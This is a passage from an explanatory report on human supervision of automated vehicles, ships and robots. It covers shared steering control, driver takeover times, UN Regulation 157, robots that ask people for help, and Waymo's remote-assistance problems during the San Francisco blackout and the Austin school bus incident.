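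The review found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust. Trust also depends on the system's reliability, its predictability, how well it supports the task and what people learned in training. An explanation can succeed without raising trust. An operator who learns that the collision-avoidance software often overlooks small boats understands it better and should trust it less. The review also found that extra layers of transparency did not always improve situation awareness.

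How much operators say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. In one simulator study in the review, 82.5 percent of cadets and 66.6 percent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems. Many nevertheless kept relying on compromised systems, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned their settings. A questionnaire alone would have made these people seem suitably cautious.

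Some designs tie explanations to the international rules for preventing collisions. A display might name the rule behind a manoeuvre and score how well the manoeuvre complies, which gives a trained navigator something familiar to check. However, the rules do not define terms such as "safe distance" in numbers, so engineers have to choose their own definitions before a computer can calculate a score. A score of 0.9 may look objective even though a different definition of safe distance could have produced 0.6.

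Operators can use only as much explanation as they have time for. Under one proposal, a single person would supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, spending about ten minutes on each every hour. Each ship would go unwatched for about 50 minutes at a time, so the operator would need to learn what had changed as well as what the ship was doing now. Zhang and colleagues report that current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship.

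Few of the proposed solutions have been tested in real conditions. Many are prototypes or exist only in 3D simulations, and evidence from ships in service is limited. One study in the review found that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency were based on subjective experience rather than experiments.

Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive interface that would change the detail, timing and form of its explanations according to the risk and the operator's workload. An overloaded operator might see only an urgent warning and a recommended action, with the reasons available later. This could prevent the distraction that spoken scores caused in the robot experiment. But the operator would then have to keep track of the interface's own modes. If no explanation appeared, the operator would have to know whether there was nothing to report about the ship or the software had withheld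 the explanation because the operator seemed too busy to read it.

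## Sharing control and handing it back

Someone who understands what a machine is doing still needs a way to change it. A person and a machine can steer the same car or robot at once, which engineers call shared control, or one can stop and let the other steer. In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person during a task.

### Blending two commands

Many shared-control systems use the blending rule from the robot-arm experiment by Belsare and colleagues:

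*u* = (1 − *α*) × person's input + *α* × machine's input

As before, *α* is the machine's share of the command *u*. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching control is a special case of blending in which one side supplies the whole command. A takeover changes *α* from 1 to 0.

Some designers fix *α* instead of raising it with the machine's confidence. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), the robot's designers chose equal weights for the operator and the software by rule of thumb.

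Blending works well when the two inputs are similar. If the person steers 3 degrees left and the machine 5 degrees left, the car steers 4 degrees left, which is probably safe if both inputs are safe.

The rule fails when there are two good routes with an obstacle between them. Imagine a crate lying in the middle of the lane. The person steers 4 degrees left to pass it and the machine steers 4 degrees right. Either would miss the crate. But with *α* = 0.5, and counting left as negative:

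*u* = 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0

The car drives straight into the crate.

Changing the shares prevents a collision only at the extremes. If the car must turn at least 3 degrees to clear the crate, it passes on the left only when *α* is 0.125 or less and on the right only when *α* is 0.875 or more.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes the general problem that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. A follow-up, *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. It traces the fault to the averaging rule's assumption that the person and the machine each have only one possible course of action.

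The proposed alternative keeps several possible courses open and looks for one that suits both the person and the machine. In a much simplified version, the machine might estimate a 70 percent chance that the person wants to pass on the left and a 30 percent chance that they want to pass on the right. Its own scores might be 0.45 for the left, 0.55 for the right, and zero for straight ahead because of the crate. Multiplying each probability by the machine's score for that course gives about 0.32 for the left and 0.17 for the right, so the car passes on the left at a safe angle. The person's strong preference for the left outweighs the machine's slightly higher score for the right, and the average of the two courses is never considered.

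The paper cites earlier proofs that this method does best at combining safety with agreement between the person and the machine. Any such proof depends on how well the machine's probabilities describe the person. If the machine misjudges which side of the crate the driver wants to pass on, it will still avoid the crate but steer to the wrong side.

### Feeling the machine steer

When a system blends a user's joystick input with its own commands, the user can push left and see the robot go straight without knowing why. Force feedback lets the user feel the difference between the two inputs. A motor moves the steering wheel or stick towards the machine's target position while the user holds it and can yield or resist.

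A simple version makes the motor's turning force *T* proportional to the disagreement:

*T* = *k*(*θ*ₘ − *θ*)

The machine's preferred wheel position is *θ*ₘ, the actual position is *θ*, and *k* sets how hard the motor pushes for each degree of difference between them. Suppose *k* is 0.5 newton metres per degree. If the driver holds the wheel 4 degrees left while the machine prefers 4 degrees right, the driver feels a torque of 4 newton metres to the right. A driver who had not seen a car on the left might then look there, and a driver who knows the right-hand side is blocked can push harder against the motor.

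Force feedback does not eliminate the averaging problem, because the wheel can still settle in the middle if the driver and the machine push equally hard. But the driver notices the conflict as it happens and can end it by letting go or pushing through. If *k* is too high, the driver may be unable to overpower the machine, and if it is too low, the driver may not notice its guidance.

Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested force feedback in *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), in which 42 people drove through curves in a simulator. When forces on the steering wheel guided them, they reversed steering direction 16 percent less often than when they drove unaided, and their largest sideways error was 11 percent smaller. The automatic controller driving alone cut the largest error by 35 percent.

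Sharing control was thus less accurate than letting the machine steer the curves alone, but the drivers were still steering, so they did not have to start again if the controller failed. The experiment is weak evidence about the crate, because a curve has only one sensible path. Force feedback also works only if the person is touching the control. On the China Airlines flight, the autopilot turned the captain's wheel, but he did not have his hands on it.

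### The stages of a takeover

A driver taking over from the car may have been reading or watching a film a moment earlier. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes its Levels 2 and 3 by whether the driver must watch the road. At Level 2 the driver must, even though the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3 the driver may do other things until the car signals them to take over.

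The driver then has to get through several stages, and the car can observe only some of them:

| Stage | What the driver does | What the car can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears, sees or feels the warning | Little, until the driver reacts |
| Looking | Turns from a phone or book to the road | Head and eye movements |
| Understanding | Works out where other vehicles are and why the car needs help | Nothing directly |
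| Deciding | Chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on | Nothing directly |
| Acting | Moves hands and feet to the controls and uses them | Pressure on the wheel and pedals |

The stages overlap, since drivers can reach for the wheel while they are still looking around.

The time available, called the time budget, runs from the warning to the moment the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, such as a collision or the end of the lane markings. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 210 metres in a 7-second budget.

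The driver cannot spend all 7 seconds on the early stages, because braking also takes distance. A car that slows by 6 metres a second every second needs 75 metres to stop from this speed. If a stationary vehicle blocks the road, the driver must start braking within the first 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds. A driver who starts after 5 seconds hits the vehicle at about 48 kilometres an hour.

### How long drivers take

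*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or a critical event to the driver's intervention. The 520 mean takeover times reported for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The wide range partly reflects how much time the drivers had. In the slowest condition, a countdown gave them 60 seconds, and they took almost 20 on average. In another experiment, people who only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, which lengthens the takeover time.

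The meta-analysis also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence about causes:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget rather than short | +1.35 seconds |
| Handheld device rather than none | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic rather than none* | +0.49 seconds |
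| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Warning rather than no warning | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual warning alone* | −1.41 seconds |

*\* Five or fewer studies.*

Holding a phone delays a takeover far more than looking at a fixed screen does, so having free hands can matter as much as paying attention. The researchers recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible. They found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't have to.

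The effect of practice suggests that the 2.72-second average is too low for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Someone who has not had to take over from their car in six months is more like a first-time participant.

An average also obscures the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. If 95 drivers take 2.5 seconds and five take 7 seconds, the average is still about 2.7. The five slow drivers would hit the stationary vehicle in the earlier example, where they had only 4.5 seconds to start braking. The original studies' averages also exclude people who never responded. The researchers therefore warn against using their results to set a generally safe time budget. Earlier reviews they cite, however, had judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver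 and 10 seconds adequate.

Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. People may respond more slowly when they know they cannot be hurt. The direction of the effects is probably more reliable than the exact number of seconds.

### Takeovers on real roads

Many real takeovers begin without a warning, because the driver dislikes what the car is doing. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 twenty-second recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems. They kept the 6,206 in which the driver continued along the lane, excluding takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

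In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started braking or steering before the system switched off, so both were in control for a while. The driver's response time in these takeovers would be negative if measured from the moment the system switched off.

The danger continued for a short time after the takeover. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the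 system switched off.

The recordings show that a driver's first touch on the pedal is a poor marker for the end of the handover, so a collision-avoidance system should keep monitoring the gap during the seconds that follow. They do not show that the takeovers caused the danger. Two vehicles that are closing on each other keep closing until the driver or the system brakes hard enough, and the recordings cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

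Wang and Zhou also found a possible reason drivers intervene. They modeled how people brake after a takeover, then used the model to calculate how a person would have driven during one second of the car's earlier approach to the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car's approach was more threatening than the model's would have been. A car with such a model might predict the takeover, or make it unnecessary by braking earlier.

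### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

A sensor in the steering wheel can detect whether someone is holding it. This is useful when the driver has to steer, but it covers only part of the last stage in the table, because it doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road. A startled driver can grab the wheel before looking at the road, and a driver who has held it for ten minutes may have been looking at a phone.

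Cameras that track the driver's eyes can detect when a driver is asleep or looking down, but they cannot confirm that a driver facing the road has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. Drivers also need time to understand the road ahead. Zilberstein cites research in which drivers failed to slow enough for a bend unless they had looked across it about 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it. A driver who takes the wheel 2 seconds before the bend meets the usual definition of a takeover but has missed the period when they needed to look.

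Quick reactions can be a bad sign. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with short time budgets responded fast but braked or steered dangerously. Warnings that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, but they might still help drivers do the right thing, a benefit researchers would miss if they measured only time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of 100 articles, therefore considers takeover time, time budget and takeover quality together.

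### What UN Regulation 157 requires

International rules for Level 3 cars cover cases where the driver does not respond. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along its lane on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. The original version, in force from 2021, limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. A revision in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes.

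When the car needs the driver to take over, it must issue a "transition demand". Some demands are predictable, such as one for a planned motorway exit. Others result from roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as the demand starts, the car must switch off whatever the driver was watching or doing on its built-in displays. It must also operate equipment that the driver will need, such as the lights, windscreen wipers and demister. The driver can override the system at any time.

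The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. Under the text the UN adopted in 2020, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. These can include blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. A driver who is reading can count as available, because the rule covers only whether the driver could respond to a demand, not whether they already understand the traffic.

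If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop. Under the 2020 text, the car had to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system had a severe failure. A car covers about 360 metres in that time at 130 kilometres an hour, and about 170 metres at the old limit. The system must keep driving during those seconds. If a collision becomes imminent, it performs an emergency manoeuvre instead of relying on the driver.

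The stop is only a fallback. The regulation lists the hard shoulder, emergency refuges and the car's own lane as possible stopping places. A car that stops in a motorway lane avoids the roadworks but becomes a hazard to the traffic behind it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks the amendments, lists four supplements to the 2023 revision, the last adopted in June 2025. They mainly concern data recording, electromagnetic interference and the roads on which the car may change lanes, rather than the handover. The United Nations treaty record shows two more amendment notices in January 2026 and lists 57 parties, not including the United States.

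### When the car only assists

Most cars that can steer themselves fall under different rules. UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance systems, which support the driver but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. Although the driver never legally hands over control, one whose attention has drifted still has to go through every stage of a takeover, possibly without a warning.

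The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2021. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak given how freely drivers could use the system. Autopilot had checked for engagement largely by detecting small forces from the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

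In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and checks. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the update was sufficient, because updated cars had continued to crash and drivers could reverse part of the change.

The 211 crashes are evidence of poor supervision, since in each one the driver had time to act but did not act soon enough. They cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall, because NHTSA would also have needed to know how far people drove with it and how often they intervened in time. The regulator's remedy was more monitoring, which can bring a driver's eyes back to the road but cannot make supervising a very uneventful drive interesting.

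### Planning the handover

A car that monitors its driver can also plan for a driver who may not be ready. Zilberstein argues that the machine's plan should include the handover and the messages that lead up to it. The planner has to estimate how engaged the person is and how long a transition will take, and it needs a way to respond if the transition is failing. His paper sets out these requirements but does not present a finished planner that meets them.

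Where a car hands over control matters as well as when. Zilberstein points out that handing control to a driver can be dangerous in fairly dense traffic or near a crossing where a pedestrian might suddenly appear. A car that predicts it will need help at a junction five kilometres ahead can ask for it on the quiet stretch before the junction.

The car needs an estimate of the driver's response time to choose when to hand back control. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a model on data from the 129-study meta-analysis, with inputs that include the driver's age, the kind of warning, the driver's other task and the urgency of the situation. The model predicts the average response time for a group under given conditions, but a planner needs an estimate for the individual driver, especially of how likely that driver is to be a slow responder.

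An invented example shows how a planner can allow for this uncertainty. A car travelling at 30 metres a second detects roadworks 1,200 metres, or 40 seconds, ahead. It cannot drive through them on its own. It could pull into a lay-by before the roadworks, but it must decide within 20 seconds whether to do so. From past data, it estimates that 97 percent of drivers are ready to take over within 20 seconds and 99 percent within 40.

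The car warns the driver at once. If the driver isn't ready after 20 seconds, it can either pull into the lay-by or drive on and keep asking. For 1,000 such journeys, the results would be:

| Plan | If the estimate is right | If only 90% are ready in 20 seconds and 95% in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on and keep asking | 10 cars reach the roadworks with no driver ready | 50 cars reach the roadworks with no driver ready |
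| Pull into the lay-by | 30 cars stop in the lay-by | 100 cars stop in the lay-by |

If the estimate is right, pulling in unnecessarily delays 20 of the 30 drivers who end up in the lay-by, because they would have been ready before the roadworks. But a mistake about how quickly drivers respond matters much less under this plan. If they are slower than estimated, more of them lose time in the lay-by, whereas under the other plan more of them arrive at the roadworks with nobody in control. In Zilberstein's terms, a strong system would pull in, because it keeps a safe state within reach however long the driver takes.

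The lay-by doesn't protect drivers whom the car wrongly classifies as ready. If five of the unready drivers put their hands on the wheel by reflex and the car registers this as a takeover, the automation switches off and they approach the roadworks without understanding what is ahead. A more cautious design would also require the driver to look at the road for a few seconds, and would keep automatic braking and steering available while the driver settled in.

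It could also lower *α* gradually instead of switching off, so that the driver feels the wheel become heavier or lighter before having sole control. This would soften the kind of sudden change in steering that the pilots with the leaking fuel tank experienced when they disconnected their autopilot. It would also bring back the problem of the crate, because the car would again be averaging two drivers' steering during the handover. A planner should therefore finish a gradual handover before the car reaches anything the two drivers might steer around on different sides.

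## When a machine should ask a person for help

A takeover hands the whole task to a person. Often a machine needs much less, such as one fact about its surroundings, and can keep control while it asks. A robotaxi might ask whether a lane is closed, and a kitchen robot might ask which of two bowls its user meant. But every question takes somebody's time, and the machine may have to stop while it waits for the answer.

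### Weighing the answer against the wait

A machine should ask for help when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of asking plus the expected loss after the answer. Suppose a mistake would cost 1,000 units. The machine makes that mistake 2 percent of the time by itself and 0.5 percent of the time with a person's help. Asking costs 5 units, which covers the person's time and the machine's delay:

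- Acting alone: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20
- Asking: 5 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 10

The machine should ask. But if the people who answer are busy, the longer delay raises the penalty for asking to 25. The total penalty is then 25 + 5 = 30, so the machine should act alone. It is just as likely to make a mistake as before, but the delay now outweighs the benefit of an answer.

If *L* is the loss from a mistake, *c* is the cost of asking, and *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ are the chances of a mistake alone and with help, the machine should ask when:

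*c* < (*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ)*L*

In the example, the right-hand side is 15, so an answer is worth at most 15. If the person is no more accurate than the machine, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the machine should not ask even if asking takes no time or effort. A machine that can safely wait for the situation to change should also weigh what it would lose by waiting.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and chose between opening the calendar, asking first, and doing nothing. Suppose the penalty is 10 for opening the calendar needlessly, 4 for failing to open it when the user wants it, and 1 for asking a question, which the user always answers correctly. The program should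 do nothing if the probability is below 25 percent, open the calendar if it is above 90 percent, and ask in between. If the penalty for asking is 2, it should ask only between 50 and 80 percent.

The rule depends on the chance of a mistake in the case at hand, which can differ greatly from the average. In the first example, the average is 2 percent, but 90 percent of cases might be easy, with a 0.2 percent chance of a mistake, and the rest hard, with an 18.2 percent chance. The machine then loses an average of 20 units per case if it never asks, 10 if it always asks, and 2.8 if it can recognise the hard cases and asks only about those.

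### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

Language models, which many robots now use to plan, can be confident and wrong, so a robot cannot simply ask whenever the model's confidence falls below some round number. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented a method called KnowNo that sets the threshold from past cases. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

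1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

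The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how many options to keep. Ren and colleagues labelled the right option in 400 example situations and recorded the probability the model had given it. For a target of 85 percent, the threshold is roughly the highest probability that 85 percent of those right options reached, with a small allowance for chance. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both bowls pass, so the robot asks. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 0.9, only that bowl would pass, and the robot would go ahead.

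In new situations of the same kind, the remaining options will then include the right one at least 85 percent of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are misleading, because a worse model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. Ren and colleagues found that the robot asked for help in 67 percent of kitchen tasks with Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the method still met its target, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of tasks.

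In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With KnowNo, the robot completed 74 percent of tasks, close to the target of 75 percent, but it asked at least one question in 92 percent of trials. When it never asked, it completed 38 percent of tasks. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less.

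The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose correct plans 87 percent of the time but completed 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If people answered 5 percent of questions wrongly and the robot asked in 67 percent of tasks, about 3 tasks in 100 could fail for that reason alone.

#### Asking the right kind of question

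A robot that does not know what its user wants needs different help from one that knows but cannot do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to separate these cases. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles both images and text then judges which descriptions fit the instruction, or chooses "none of the above".

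If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user a question, such as whether the block should go in the left or the right hole. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. This order saves effort because guiding a robot arm takes much longer than answering a question, which takes a few seconds. Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's judgement.

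Conformal prediction is harder to apply to tasks with many steps because it assumes that new cases resemble the examples, and a robot's early actions change the situations it meets later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this assumption is less plausible for sequences of decisions. KnowNo deals with the problem by treating a whole sequence as one example and using the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option anywhere in it. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets the threshold by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, because uncertainty can be high for a single movement that doesn't affect the result.

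KnowNo also differs from the asking rule in that its user chooses an acceptable rate of mistakes and the method counts every mistake equally. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave counts the same as putting an apple in the wrong bin. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that can either use a conformal threshold or plan ahead by weighing the completion of its task against a penalty for each action and question. The second approach is closer to Horvitz's, but someone has to choose a number for each penalty.

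#### Asking when help is likely to work

Uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason to ask, because the person may not be able to help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. These estimates correspond to *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ in the asking rule. The training data came from 134 simulated exploration missions, in which people could help a stuck robot by marking a point on the map for it to drive to.

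Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor site. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. Each person did three 10-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used what it had learned.

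| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then to progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule produced fewer interruptions and better results. Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed rule easy to understand because it responded to things they could see, such as the robot standing still. The experiment had 20 participants at one site, so it cannot show how well the method would work elsewhere. Each robot also had its own supervisor, who was always available to answer.

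### How many machines one person can serve

Companies want one person to help many machines. A common formula uses two quantities: neglect time, which is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can serve:

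Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can manage, is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6. The person has time to help five other robots while the first works alone, and the added 1 counts the first robot.

This works only if the robots ask one after another, because the person cannot help two at once. If the working and helping times still average 10 and 2 minutes but vary at random, a standard queueing calculation (with exponentially distributed times) shows that each of the six robots waits nearly 3 minutes on average before help begins. The person is still idle 19 percent of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

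Requests that coincide by chance are a nuisance, but an event that makes every machine request help at once is much worse. Suppose a company has 70 agents who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,500 cars each send a request every 5 minutes, 300 requests arrive each minute, and the queue initially grows by 160 a minute.

The queue eventually stops growing because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another request. If each car drives for 5 minutes after an answer before it asks again, about 730 cars will be waiting at any moment, each for a little over 5 minutes, so the cars would spend more time stopped than driving. The formula gives a fan-out of 11 in these conditions, which is enough for only 770 cars.

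Under the asking rule, cars should ask for help less often as the queue grows, because a longer wait makes asking less worthwhile. Each request also delays every car behind it in the queue, so a car that accounts only for its own journey asks too often.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs the best-documented service of this kind, although much about it remains private. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) explains that the company's agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a car's software requests information, an agent gives advice, which the software can use or reject. This is remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving. Tesla, by contrast, told a US senator that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour.

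About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and talks to emergency services.

The figures amount to about 43 cars for each agent. If each request took 30 seconds, the fan-out formula would require each car to go about 21 minutes between requests, even with perfect spacing. Some cars are parked or charging at any time, so the rest could request help more often. The real interval is unknown outside the company. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff helped their vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back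 Seat Operators* (2026).

The median one-way signal delay was 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Such a delay matters less when the car does its own steering and braking. An agent takes far longer than a quarter of a second to read a question and look at the scene, and a car in a queue may wait for minutes.

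### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across a large area. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm this first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the responses (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025).

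The delays left cars standing at intersections with their hazard lights on. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. One car can stop several times, so there may have been fewer cars than stops.

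People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and firefighters, police or other emergency workers moved at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

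In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible explanations. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connection, the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning more requests than its agents could handle. Three days after the blackout, Waymo described a backlog of requests, which fits the third explanation best, but it did not say how well it managed the queue.

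Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because the first car to get an answer may be unable to move until the car in front gets one too. Agents need to see which car is holding up the rest, but a system that handles each car separately does not show them.

Where the cars waited during the blackout was also a problem. A robotaxi stopped in an intersection may keep its own passengers safe, but it blocks the ambulance behind it. A car should therefore try to reach the side of the road before it asks for help, or ask before it reaches the intersection.

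Waymo said it had designed its confirmation requests during its early operations and was changing them to suit a larger fleet. It planned to tell cars when there was a power outage so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This information lowers *p*ₐ in the asking rule by giving the car a fact that would otherwise have come from an agent. It also avoids having 1,000 cars ask 1,000 people about the same blackout.

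At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. But SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have enough staff to respond faster.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules that require backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that operators should have to get further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. This makes sense because the risk grows faster than the fleet. A few agents can clear up ten stalled cars, but 1,500 can block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need. Extra staff would help, but a company would have to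 pay many of them to sit idle on ordinary days. An earthquake could also cut the connection between the cars and the staff, so the cars would still need a way to clear the road without their help.

### The school bus in Austin

In the blackout, answers came late. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an answer came promptly enough but was wrong. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary sequence:

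1. At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
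6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The car had acted correctly before it asked a person for help, but the answer caused it to pass the bus illegally. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

#### What the Senate report suggested

Senator Markey's staff wrote their report after the NTSB released these facts. They asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence, whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice.

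A missing licence is an unlikely explanation because this agent was in Michigan and, according to the report, the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence are overseas. The NTSB has not said what licence the agent held.

Delay is not a convincing explanation either. The NTSB has not published the delay on this connection, but Waymo gives 150 milliseconds as typical for its American centres. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture that was a fraction of a second old should have shown them. A frozen or blurred picture, which is a different fault, could have misled the agent.

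The staff's last question is the strongest. Every company had assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo had said its software could reject suggestions. That protection works when the car has better information than the agent, such as when an agent tells it to drive through a wall that its sensors can detect. But a car asks whether a bus's signals are active because it is unsure, so it has less basis for rejecting that answer than almost any other advice.

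Even so, the car need not treat the answer as certain. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer to such questions 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

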